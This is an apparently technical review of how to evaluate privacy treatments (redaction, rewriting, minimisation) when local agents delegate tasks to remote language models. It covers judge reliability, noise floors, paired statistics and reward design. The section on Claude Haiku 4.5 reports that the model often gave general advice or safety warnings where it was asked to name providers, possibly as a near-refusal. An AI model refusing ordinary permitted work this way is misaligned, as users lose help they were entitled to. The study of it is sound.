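These percentages correspond to 17 of 24 pairs and 17 of 26. The 65.4% is weak evidence by itself, because two of the three possible choices counted as agreement, so people choosing at random would agree about two-thirds of the time. The contrast between the rows is more convincing, because people preferred the reference in 71% of the pairs the judge failed but in at most 35% of the pairs it passed.

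So the judge did pick up real differences in quality, but about a third of its verdicts were wrong by human standards. The errors nearly cancelled out in this sample, where the judge passed 26 pairs and people would have passed about 24, but they may not in a sample with a different mix of good and bad answers. With only 26 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 81%. This uncertainty matters for PAPILLON because its best version beat its local model by only four points, or nine or ten of 237 requests.

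### Why overlap needs a second unprotected run

Seeam and colleagues measure overlap with candidate recall, the share of providers in the unprotected reply that reappear in the treated reply:

candidate recall = |U ∩ T| / |U|

U is the set of providers in the unprotected reply, and T is the set in the treated reply. Two entries match if they refer to the same provider, even if they are formatted differently. With GPT-4o-mini as the remote model, PrivScope's candidate recall was 54.1%.

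Minimisation may not have caused all of the 46% loss. A language model can answer the same payload differently each time, so a second unprotected run might also have lost many of the providers. The amount by which two unprotected runs differ is the noise floor. Minimisation would account for a loss of about 6 points if 60% of the providers reappeared in a second unprotected run, and about 41 points if 95% did. Seeam and colleagues report no second unprotected run, and they leave candidate recall blank for the unprotected condition because that run is the reference.

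*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) likewise argues that the overlap between lists of brands recommended by two AI companies' models can be interpreted only by comparing it with the overlap between reruns of one model. Several other studies use Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either, to measure how much such lists change from run to run. Two lists of five that share three items have a Jaccard overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, although 60% of each list reappears in the other. For lists of equal length with a Jaccard overlap of J, the share of each list that reappears in the other is 2J/(1 + J), and this share is roughly comparable to candidate recall.

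*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 shopping and business prompts 30 times each in one day, on four set-ups of two models with web search. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) sent 117 real product questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of brand recommendations in several industries, reports the highest figures.

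| Study and set-up | Jaccard overlap | Approximate share that reappears |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, same query | 0.79–0.84 | 88–91% |
| Jack and colleagues, same prompt | 0.50–0.61 | 67–76% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, AI Overviews | 0.42 | 59% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, Gemini | 0.29 | 45% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT | 0.18 | 30% |
| Jack and colleagues, reworded prompt | 0.29 | 45% |

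PrivScope's 54.1% falls inside this range, so it could reflect anything from no damage to a great deal. These studies can't supply the missing noise floor because they used other models and mostly asked about products and brands. A neighbourhood may have only a few dentists, which could make a list of them steadier. The figures from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are also lower bounds, because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

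Changing search results explain only part of the variation. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), the top recommendation changed over six identical runs for four of six prompts, even with a fixed model version and web search switched off. A study by the company SparkToro, described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, put the chance of getting the same list twice at less than 1 in 100.

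When Jack and colleagues changed only the phrasing of a prompt, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customers), the overlap fell well below that of identical reruns. They work for a company, Unusual, and criticise tools that track brands in AI answers, so they may have a commercial interest in this result. But a treated payload nearly always has different wording, so some of the lost overlap may come from the phrasing rather than the missing information. To separate the two, a researcher could add a run with a reworded payload that keeps every detail.

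A yes/no criterion may vary much less between runs than a list does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that whether a reply named any product changed between repeats for only 11% to 13% of questions. But a criterion this loose can miss a serious loss. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the remote model, Presidio's candidate recall was 7.5%, yet the judges found 63% of the replies usable. PrivScope reached 69.6% recall with the same model, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain Presidio's result. Seeam and colleagues say redaction often removed the location. When it did, the remote model may have listed practices in the wrong place.

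### When the unprotected run fails

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 as the remote model are the hardest to interpret. The judges found only 9% of its replies usable with no protection and 17% usable with PrivScope's payloads, so withholding information seems to have nearly doubled task success.

Seeam and colleagues read all 400 of Haiku's replies, 100 for each of the four payload conditions. Haiku often gave general advice, safety warnings or broad instructions instead of naming providers, including in the unprotected condition. They attribute the low scores to how this model handles the task, not to minimisation. They suggest that exact addresses and the names of earlier providers may have triggered something like a refusal, and that PrivScope helped by removing them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a difference of eight tasks in 100 could be due to chance.

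A success criterion that is rarely met even without privacy protection can't measure how much protection reduces task completion. Haiku's success rate was 9% without protection, so it could fall by at most nine points, even if a treatment deleted the whole payload. With Presidio the rate was 1%, which looks only eight points worse even though almost all the successes were lost.

Seeam and colleagues recommend candidate recall as an additional measure, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the unprotected reply names no providers, the formula divides by zero, and they don't explain how they scored such tasks. Presidio's recall with Haiku was 21.3%, even though the judges found only one reply in 100 usable. Either the average covers only the few tasks where the unprotected reply named providers, or the judges rejected many replies that named providers.

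It would be better to test the criterion on unprotected payloads before comparing treatments. If the model gives general advice, the researcher can add an instruction to return named practices, worded the same way in every condition, or drop the model under a rule set in advance.

Keeping only the tasks that passed in one unprotected run would create a new error. Suppose Haiku names providers at random in 9% of its replies, whatever the payload contains. About nine of 100 tasks would pass the first time, and only about one of those nine would pass again. Any treatment tested on those nine tasks would seem to make about eight of them fail. Requiring several unprotected passes for each task reduces this error.

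### Before or after the local model finishes

Seeam and colleagues judge the remote model's reply before the local model ranks or filters the practices, whereas Siyan and colleagues judge the local model's final answer.

Judging the remote reply shows how the treatment affected the delegated step, but it can be unfair to a system that deliberately withholds details. If the system doesn't share the user's insurance, for example, the remote model's list may look worse than it will after the local model filters it. Judging the final answer assesses what the user receives, but the result also depends on the local model.

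Final accuracy can depend heavily on the local model. Huang and colleagues used the same trained rewriter and the same remote model with three different local models. On the medical questions, final accuracy was 41.2% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 62.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and 66.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. Since the same rewriter prepared the payloads, nearly all of that 25-point range must come from the last step on the device. For Presidio, the redaction tool, they scored the remote model's reply as the final answer, and accuracy was 64.2%. The rewriter therefore scored higher than Presidio with Llama-3.1-8B and lower with the two Qwen models, but this comparison mixes the effect of rewriting versus redacting with the effect of measuring accuracy at different steps.

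A capable local model can also mask a weak remote model's poor performance. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.3% for parity on unprotected queries, but PAPILLON scored 83.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo as its remote model. Most of that quality probably came from the local model, which scored nearly as well alone. Researchers therefore also need to test the local model by itself to see what delegation added.

In other cases, the remote reply is good but the final answer is wrong. One user in Siyan and colleagues' data asked for a rewrite of an email that proposed sending an Uber to collect a colleague's equipment. PAPILLON asked the remote model how to ship sensitive electronics and received a thorough answer. The final email recommended a carrier such as FedEx or UPS instead of the Uber. This example scored zero for both leakage and quality. A judge who saw only the treated prompt and the remote reply would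 have found nothing wrong, so any judge of the remote reply needs to see the original request.

Scoring both stages takes little extra work once the researcher has logged them, and it helps locate the failure. If the remote reply is poor, the payload may have lacked something the remote model needed. If the reply is good but the final answer is poor, the local model either sent the wrong request or misused the reply.

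### Choosing a criterion before seeing the results

Verifying the result works well for tasks with a known right outcome, such as exam questions, code with tests, or bookings on a test website. For the dentist search, the researcher could build a fixed directory of practices and check whether the final choice is nearby, takes the insurance and has a free appointment. If the search must use live information, a judge can check the same conditions one by one, which is safer than asking whether the reply is "usable" in general.

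Parity is often the best available criterion for letters, advice and summaries, because they have no single right answer. Overlap makes sense when the researcher has measured the noise floor and the items themselves matter, for example when a user wants every practice in a small area that takes a particular insurer. Retention of essential spans is useful for training a rewriter or finding out why a task failed, but it can't show that a task succeeded.

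The researcher should choose the main criterion before seeing any results, because the choice can change which treatment wins. On Huang and colleagues' general requests, with Qwen2.5-7B as the local model, PAPILLON kept more essential spans than the method of Ngong and colleagues (63.4% against 50.1%) but scored lower on parity (93.5% against 96.0%). A researcher who had already seen these results could favour either system by choosing which criterion to report as utility.

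The judge model, its exact instructions, the rule for ties and the stage at which it judges also need to be fixed in advance. Yagubyan found that two judge models agreed on only 76% of questions, and that rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Repeating each comparison helps with random noise. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

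## Holding the workflow fixed so that only the treatment differs

Suppose an agent that uses redaction completes fewer tasks than one that uses minimisation. Redaction may be the cause, but the agent may also have had harder tasks, a weaker local model or a remote model that the provider had just updated. A fixed-workflow experiment rules out these other explanations by running the same tasks under every treatment and keeping everything else fixed.

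Seeam and colleagues varied only the treatment when they tested PrivScope on 100 requests for medical appointments. Each run is one complete delegated task, from writing the payload to finishing the job on the device. The four conditions are no treatment, rewriting, redaction with Presidio, and minimisation with PrivScope. The request, the working state, both models and the criteria for success are the same in all four. Each run makes only one remote call, so the number of opportunities for disclosure is also the same.

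### Where the 100 tasks come from

Seeam and colleagues started with 50 "seeds", each a selection from a list of services, constraints and sensitive facts. One seed is for a diagnostic visit in the earliest weekday slot, and its sensitive facts are eczema, an "STD concern", a night shift and "bus after 6". They then had GPT-4o-mini write two differently worded requests from each seed and told it to copy every sensitive fact word for word.

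Copying makes the facts easy to count but the requests less realistic. Real users hint at sensitive facts, misspell them or describe them at length, which makes them harder for a treatment to find and for a researcher to count. Every request contains three or four sensitive facts, so the experiment measures how treatments handle oversharing but not how often people overshare.

The variety is limited too, because the list has only 18 medical facts. Each seed uses two, so a fact appears in five or six seeds on average. A treatment that handles "STD concern" badly could fail several tasks for the same reason.

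GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests and is also one of the three remote models, although Seeam and colleagues describe the model that wrote the requests as "decoupled" from the remote models. Requests in its own style may be easier for it to answer. This is a bigger problem for comparing remote models than for comparing treatments, since all the treatments start from the same requests.

### What to freeze

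| What to keep the same | What can go wrong if it changes |
|---|---|
| Requests, including their wording | One treatment gets easier tasks |
| Working state, reset before every run | Later runs can use results that earlier runs stored |
| Untreated payload | One treatment starts from a more revealing text |
| Treatment settings, chosen on other tasks | The treatment fits the test tasks and looks better than it is |
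| Local model and its instructions | A better final step hides a worse payload |
| Remote model, its settings and its search tools | An update or new search results look like an effect of the treatment |
| Judge, its instructions and the code that reads answers | The standard for success shifts between treatments |

Keeping the same local model doesn't guarantee the same payload, because a language model can write a different text each time. If it includes the home address before redaction but leaves it out before minimisation, minimisation will look better because of that chance difference. The researcher should therefore have the local model write each payload once, save it, and apply every treatment to the saved copy. Seeam and colleagues log the payload before and after treatment, but they don't say whether all four treatments started from one saved text. When Siyan and colleagues compared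 several remote models, they similarly saved the prompts PAPILLON had already treated, so that each model received the same ones.

The log should also contain what left the device. Software between the treatment and the remote model may add system instructions or tool results, or resend the call after an error. A leak count based only on the treatment's output would miss these additions.

Each log entry needs a task number that is the same in every condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work to tools, kept the outcome of every task but didn't link the outcomes across conditions. It therefore couldn't compare the conditions task by task, although the comparison would have needed no new model calls.

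Changing how answers are scored can change the results even if the answers stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced one version of a judge model with the next and had it score the same research proposals. In one case, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the code that extracts an answer from a reply, and a model's accuracy on a maths test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A researcher who saves the replies can score them all again with one judge and one set of code.

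Treatment settings are easy to overlook. Siyan and colleagues tuned PAPILLON's prompts on requests separate from the 237 test requests. PrivScope needs similar tuning to set how much detail it sends for each type of information. Seeam and colleagues tuned it on "representative tasks" but did not say whether these overlapped with the 100 test tasks.

The remote model is the hardest part to hold fixed. Even with randomness turned off, the same model can give different answers on different hardware. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the outputs of two machines diverged in this way after a few hundred tokens. Live search results also change. A researcher who can't freeze the model or the search results can run all the treatments for each task close together in time, rather than on different days.

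### A test that changed two things at once

Seeam and colleagues also tested PrivScope and rewriting with five local models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own payloads and then treated them, so the untreated text was no longer the same across models. PrivScope's leakage rate ranged from 50% to 97% across the five models, and its leakage severity from 18% to 63%. A model may have a low figure because it accurately identifies what the task needs, or because it wrote a short payload with little to remove.

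Seeam and colleagues acknowledge that the figures combine both steps, and they attribute most of PrivScope's variation to the writing. They point to phi3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that wrote long payloads. PrivScope took about 9.7 seconds per payload with phi3 and 3.1 seconds with the slightly smaller Llama 3.2. Longer payloads contain more items to judge, so the explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it.

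To separate the two steps, a researcher could have each of the five models treat the saved payloads of all five, which makes 25 combinations. In a smaller version with nine combinations, all five models treat the payloads that one of them wrote, and that model also treats the payloads of the other four.

PrivScope and rewriting can still be compared within each local model, provided both started from the same payloads. But this test made no remote calls, so it can't show whether the payloads that leaked least still contained enough information for the task.

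### Two reference conditions

A treatment's scores are hard to interpret without two other conditions. The unprotected condition shows what the workflow can do when nothing is withheld. The local-only condition sends nothing and shows what the user could have had with no disclosure to the remote provider. Siyan and colleagues measured both for PAPILLON, with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one:

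| Condition | Answers at least as good as the reference | Private units disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Remote model, unprotected request | 88.2% | 100% |

The local model achieved most of the quality without sending anything. Full disclosure added 6.7 points to the local model's score, and PAPILLON gained 4 of those points by disclosing 7.5% of the private units. Without the local-only score, a reader would see PAPILLON well ahead of redaction and might credit delegation for most of its 85.5%.

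Redaction did worse than sending nothing, but it might have scored higher if the local model had finished the answer, as it did for PAPILLON.

Seeam and colleagues have no local-only condition, so it's unclear how many of PrivScope's successes needed the remote model. The local model can't perform the search, but their judges also accept replies that contain only "next-step information". A small model could advise the user to ask their insurer for a list of dentists, and some judges might pass that.

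Two easy additions would test the experiment itself. Kaplan's study of methods for speeding up language models included one that, in theory, leaves the distribution of the model's outputs unchanged. Any measured loss of quality would therefore point to a fault in the code, and this check exposed two faults during development. The equivalent for payloads is to run a treatment's whole procedure with instructions to keep everything. Kaplan also included methods already known to reduce quality, to check that the judge detected the drop. A search for a dentist could test this for payloads if the location were deliberately removed. If the judge rates those replies just as usable, the criterion is too loose.

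### What 87 against 82 can show

With GPT-4o-mini as the remote model, the judges found 87 of 100 replies usable without protection and 82 of 100 with PrivScope. If these results came from two separate sets of 100 tasks, the usual formula for a 95% interval on the difference would give a margin of:

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.10

The result is a loss of 5 points, plus or minus 10. It is compatible with anything from a 15-point loss to a 5-point gain.

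The two conditions used the same tasks, so a researcher can compare them task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison for language models because it removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. For yes/no outcomes, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores tasks with the same outcome in both conditions and compares the number that succeeded only without the treatment (lost) with the number that succeeded only with it (gained). If the treatment makes no difference, each task whose outcome changed is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

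Totals of 87 and 82 mean that PrivScope lost five more tasks than it gained, but many combinations would produce that difference:

| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | McNemar's exact p | Approximate 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | −9.3 to −0.7 points |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 | −12.5 to +2.5 points |
| 18 | 13 | 0.47 | −15.9 to +5.9 points |

The first row is the strongest evidence of a loss that these totals allow. Even that row misses the usual threshold of 0.05, because five coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Seeam and colleagues don't report how many tasks changed in each direction, so we can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

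In the first row, the approximate interval excludes zero although the exact test isn't significant, because the approximation works poorly when only five tasks changed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar problems in simulations. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests, including paired ones.

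PAPILLON's lead of about nine requests over its local model could be strong or weak evidence that delegation helped, depending on the missing counts. The p-value is 0.004 if PAPILLON improved nine answers and worsened none, but about 0.26 if it improved 30 and worsened 21.

### Two wordings are not two independent tasks

The calculations for PrivScope treat the 100 requests as independent, but they come from 50 seeds, each worded two ways. If PrivScope removes a detail that one wording needs, it may well remove the same detail from the other. Suppose the five lost tasks are both wordings of two seeds and one wording of a third. Then only three seeds got worse, and the same coin-toss calculation gives p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

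If the changes in outcome for two wordings of a seed have a correlation of ρ, the 100 requests provide about as much information as 100/(1 + ρ) independent ones, or about 67 when ρ is 0.5. The simplest remedy is to average the two wordings of each seed and analyse the 50 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases to estimate the uncertainty. Seeam and colleagues could have learned more from the same number of calls by using 100 seeds with one wording each.

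### What repeated runs add

A task can succeed in one run and fail in the next without any change in treatment. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard maths and programming problems, only 31 had the same outcome both times. If a treatment changes the outcome of 15 tasks in 100, much of that could be run-to-run noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run noise from the noise that comes from choosing one set of tasks rather than another:

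total variance = variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task

Running every task several times in each condition and averaging the results reduces the second part. This helped a lot in Wang's comparisons of models, where the second part was usually the larger one. On a 164-problem programming test, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points were enough.

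Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of one model's score. For a score of 87% on 100 tasks, the 95% margin is about 6.6 points, so a 5-point loss would probably not be distinguishable from noise. The rule comes from tests whose questions have correct answers and may not hold for a judge's opinion of what is usable.

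A researcher who runs each of 100 tasks ten times should average the runs for each task before comparing the tasks. The 1,000 results are not independent because they come from only 100 tasks, and treating them as independent makes the error look too small, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, warns.

The number of tasks the experiment needs also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs could show precisely how PrivScope affects these 100 requests, but the researcher needs more seeds to estimate its effect on medical bookings in general.

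### "No significant loss" is not equivalence

A result of "no significant loss" may mean only that the experiment was too small to detect one. With only five tasks, for example, a treatment that made all five fail would still give p = 0.0625.

Singh describes how to test for equivalence instead. Before seeing any results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable. The treatment counts as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. For a privacy treatment, usually only losses matter, so the researcher can check only the worse end of the interval.

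Seeam and colleagues describe PrivScope's task success as "close to the unprotected baseline". The 90% intervals for the three rows in the table of lost and gained tasks extend to losses of about 9, 11 and 14 points, so the results can't rule out a loss that many users would notice.

The number of tasks needed depends on the margin m and on d, the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction:

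n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

This gives an 80% chance of showing that any loss is smaller than m, if the treatment truly causes none. Suppose 15% of tasks change outcome, as in the middle row:

| Largest acceptable loss | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 93 |
| 5 points | 371 |
| 2 points | 2,319 |

The experiment needs many more tasks if the treatment causes a small real loss. With a true loss of 2 points and a margin of 5, it has to resolve the remaining 3 points, which takes about 1,030 tasks. Singh also applies the formula to equivalence in both directions, but this gives only about a 60% chance of showing equivalence. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the intended 80% and raises the number of tasks required by about 39%.

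*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, compared 15 pairs of conditions, with 530 cases per condition. Only three pairs were equivalent within 5 points, although all 15 were equivalent within 10.

A treatment can change the results on individual tasks without changing the total. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. In 145 of them the two had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they had answered different questions correctly. Some of these changes may be noise, which is another reason to repeat the unprotected condition. If researchers report lost and gained tasks separately, readers can see whether a treatment is harmless or helps some users at the expense of others.

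### What a single frozen call leaves out

A fixed workflow makes the comparison fair by removing some of what a real agent does. If the remote model replies by asking which part of the city the user lives in, the run ends once that reply is scored. A real local model might answer with the neighbourhood, or give up on the treated payload and send the full address. A treatment that removes too much from the payload could therefore look the most private in the experiment but disclose more in actual use.

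While tuning PrivScope offline, Seeam and colleagues retry a task by starting with the vaguest form of a detail and making it more specific until the task succeeds. They argue that this discloses no more personal information than sending the final version straight away, because an exact address already reveals the city. This holds when each new payload contains everything in the last one, at the same level of detail or finer. But suppose the first payload gives the user's neighbourhood and the week, and the second gives only the city but the exact day. The provider then knows the neighbourhood and the exact day, although neither payload contained both.

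Resetting the working state has a similar drawback. It stops one run from affecting the next, but it also hides how disclosure builds up as an agent stores its results and reuses them in later tasks. To measure this buildup, a researcher has to log every call while the agent continues without a reset. After the first call, the researcher can no longer give each treatment the same payload, because each reply affects what the local model sends next.

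## Redaction, rewriting and minimisation compared on a single delegated call

Three studies compare these treatments on a single delegated call. Seeam and colleagues compared minimisation with redaction and rewriting, Siyan and colleagues compared PAPILLON's rewriting with redaction, and Huang and colleagues tested redaction and three kinds of rewriting on DelegateCI-Bench. The three studies' rankings disagree in places, often because of how each treatment changes the text.

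### One dental payload, treated five ways

Suppose Ana Silva tells her agent, "Find me a dentist near home who takes my insurance. I've had tooth pain for three days." The local model adds details from its working state and produces the payload shown in the first row of the table. The other rows illustrate how each method would change that payload under its published rules; they are not real outputs.

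| Treatment | What the remote model might receive |
|---|---|
| None | "Find a dentist for Ana Silva, 14 Bank Street, Leith, who has had tooth pain for three days and takes antidepressants. Insurer: Northfield, member number NF-204771. Free Tuesday 14 April after 3 pm. Went to Harbour Skin Clinic in March." |
| Redaction | "Find a dentist for PERSON, 14 Bank Street, LOCATION, who has had tooth pain for DATE and takes antidepressants. Insurer: Northfield, member number NF-204771. Free DATE after DATE. Went to Harbour Skin Clinic in DATE." |
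| Rewriting, one generic prompt | "Please find a dentist in Leith who accepts Northfield insurance and can see a patient with three days of tooth pain, who takes antidepressants, on the afternoon of Tuesday 14 April." |
| Rewriting, PAPILLON | "How can someone with tooth pain find a local dental practice that accepts their insurance?" |
| Rewriting that separates essential details from the rest | "Find a dentist in Leith who takes Northfield insurance and can treat tooth pain." |
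| Minimisation, PrivScope | "Find dental practices in Leith that accept Northfield insurance." |

The redacted version still mentions the antidepressants and the skin clinic but not Leith, which the search needs. The generic rewrite drops the name and address but keeps most of the rest. PAPILLON's version reveals almost nothing, but the remote model would probably reply with advice on finding a dentist instead of a list of practices.

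### How Presidio redacts

Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool, works in two steps, neither of which depends on the task. An analyser finds sensitive strings, using fixed patterns for items such as phone numbers and a language-processing model for names and places. An anonymiser then replaces each string with a label for its type.

Redaction removes only the types of information it can detect. Seeam and colleagues say it may remove an insurance number like the one in Ana's payload, but Huang and colleagues found that it left some identifiers, diagnoses and device names untouched.

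Some systems replace a sensitive detail with a realistic but false one. Liu and colleagues compared this with removing the detail, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the remote model and an automatic quality model to score the answers. When the user wanted a specific task done, removing health details scored 14 points higher than replacing them, on a scale with no natural unit. A false condition can lead the remote model to solve the wrong problem. If the payload said "back pain" instead of "tooth pain", the search might return physiotherapists.

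In supportive conversation, replacing health details did slightly better than removing them, by 1.6 points, perhaps because the remote model still had details to respond to sympathetically. Health details made up only about 3% of the sensitive statements in the full collection, so both results may rest on few examples.

### Four kinds of rewriting

The simplest kind of rewriting uses one prompt. Seeam and colleagues prompted the local model to rewrite the payload, "keep details that may help find relevant options" and keep the request "natural, specific, and actionable". They described the model as "privacy-conscious" in the prompt but included only one guideline about privacy, which was to be mindful of sensitive information "when not required". A model that follows these instructions will keep a lot of detail, so this is a weak test of what rewriting can do.

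PAPILLON uses separate prompts for writing the remote request and merging the reply, and Siyan and colleagues tuned both automatically. An optimiser proposed new wordings over 200 trials and tested them on 150 training requests and 150 validation requests. It tried to maximise:

score = (quality − leakage + well-formedness) / 2

Quality is the yes/no parity score, leakage is the share of private units sent, and well-formedness is 1 if the text is a proper prompt with no preamble. A version that reveals every private unit but gets a good answer scores 0.5, as does one that reveals nothing and gets a bad answer. Because the private units are explicit identifiers, mentioning Ana's antidepressants would probably not lower the score.

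Leakage seems to depend heavily on the tuning objective. When Li and colleagues retuned PAPILLON, they replaced the objective's leakage term with their estimate of how many people fit the payload. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, quality rose from 74.7% to 82.8%, but leakage rose from 24.9% to 35.8%. In the original study, tuning with the leakage term had cut leakage from 17.4% to 7.5% for the same model. The missing term may not explain the whole difference, because Li and colleagues also used a different optimiser and judge, and leakage fell for two of their six local models.

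In Ngong and colleagues' method, the local model works in three stages. It identifies the subject and the task, sorts sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and rephrases the request to remove or blur the non-essential ones. Huang and colleagues call this method PUFT, after the title of the original paper. Like minimisation, it judges each detail, but it lets the model choose the final wording and has no fixed levels of detail.

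PUFT was designed for people typing into a chatbot, who can edit the reformulated prompt or go back to the original before sending it. About 76% of participants in Ngong and colleagues' evaluation preferred the reformulated prompts. An agent that delegates in the background has no natural point for a user to review the prompt, and Huang and colleagues' tests don't include this step.

Rewriting a whole payload at once may also get harder as the payload grows. *Privasis* (2026) reports that even frontier models struggle to sanitise long records, so it splits each record into smaller chunks.

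### Training a rewriter with a reward

Huang and colleagues' own rewriter is Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of each training request, and a formula gives each version a score, called the reward. Training then makes versions that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

Huang and colleagues calculate the reward in three steps:

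1. If any non-essential sensitive detail appears in the rewrite, the reward is −1, whatever else the rewrite does well.
2. Otherwise, the reward starts from ρ, the share of essential details kept, raised to a power α between 0 and 1.
3. A length factor then reduces the reward if the rewrite is longer than a target version written by a stronger model.

For a rewrite with no leak, this gives:

reward = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − length / target length))

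Suppose a request has four essential details and the rewrite keeps three, so ρ is 0.75. With α set to 0.5 for illustration, the second step gives 0.87. If the rewrite is one and a half times the target length, the length factor is 0.61 and the reward falls to 0.53. If it also mentions the antidepressants, the reward is −1. Unlike PAPILLON's formula, this one doesn't let a better answer make up for a leak.

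The exponent α gives the most credit for the first details kept. With α at 0.5, keeping one of the four details scores 0.5, while going from three to four adds only 0.13. This gives the model a useful signal early in training, when its rewrites lose nearly everything. The length factor stops the model from padding the rewrite with harmless text to try to cover more essential details.

To check that both main parts were necessary, Huang and colleagues retrained the model with each one removed in turn. Without the penalty for leaks, the share of general requests with a leak rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the reward for essential details, that share fell to 3.3%, but the share of essential details kept in medical requests fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

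The reward is computed only from labelled text, so training needs no calls to the remote model, but the rewriter also learns any mistakes in the labels. The reward also gives no credit for making an essential detail less specific. If the label is a full address, replacing it with a neighbourhood earns nothing extra and may count as losing the detail. The rewriter therefore learns to leave out unnecessary facts but gets little training in avoiding excess precision in the necessary ones.

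The leak penalty also has a gap. Before scoring, Huang and colleagues drop any non-essential detail whose words overlap with an essential one, so that the model isn't penalised for keeping what the task needs. If "back pain" is essential and "chest pain" isn't, the model might be able to disclose both without a penalty because they share the word "pain".

### PrivScope's four steps

PrivScope also makes a separate decision about each detail, but it treats details from the user's request differently from those in the working state. Seeam and colleagues describe four steps:

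1. **Extraction and local binding.** The system compares the payload with the user's stored profile, applies patterns for dates, email addresses and similar strings, and uses a language parser to find looser items such as symptoms. It moves names, contact details, account numbers and payment details to a table that never leaves the device.
2. **Necessity check by origin.** The local model looks at all the remaining items together and marks each one for the cloud or for local use only. An item it isn't confident about stays local. Items from the working state can go out only if the current request explicitly depends on them, and items the system can't trace always stay local.
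3. **Abstraction to a calibrated level.** For each item that passes, the system looks up how specific it should be for this type of task. These levels come from earlier offline trials that started with the vaguest form and stopped at the first that worked.
4. **Local completion.** When the list of practices arrives, the local model ranks and filters it using the exact address, calendar and insurance details, then fills in the booking form.

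Ana's name, street address and member number stay on the device. Details about her calendar, antidepressants and skin clinic come from the working state, and her request doesn't depend on them, so they stay on the device too. PrivScope can send her neighbourhood and insurer because she asked for a dentist near home who takes her insurance. The insurer's name has no useful vaguer form, so PrivScope sends it unchanged.

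If Ana had asked only for "a dentist", a local model that applied the second step strictly would keep her location on the device, since her request wouldn't explicitly depend on it. The remote model would then have no location to search, so the local model would have to ask Ana where to look or interpret the rule more loosely.

The extraction step is also a weak point. Any text that PrivScope doesn't recognise as an item counts as connecting text, which it uses to assemble the final payload. A sensitive phrase that the extractor misses can therefore reach the remote model without passing the necessity check. This may be one reason 88% of PrivScope's payloads still contained at least one listed sensitive fact. Seeam and colleagues list handling implicit and domain-specific phrases as future work.

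### PrivScope's results against redaction and a generic rewrite

All four conditions used the same 100 requests for medical appointments and Llama 3.2 (3B) as the local model.

| Measure | No treatment | Rewriting | Redaction | Minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable replies, GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 86% | 73% | 82% |
| Usable replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
| Candidate recall, GPT-4o-mini | – | 49.9% | 25.5% | 54.1% |
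| Candidate recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 58.8% | 7.5% | 69.6% |
| Recovery rate | 64.3% | 39.6% | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| Leakage severity | 81.2% | 63.2% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Injection severity | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Redaction clearly damaged the search. If we treat each condition as a separate sample of 100 tasks, redaction lost 14 ± 11 points with GPT-4o-mini and 26 ± 11 points with Gemini. Rewriting and minimisation were too close to rank on usable replies. Their four-point gap with GPT-4o-mini has a margin of error of about 10 points.

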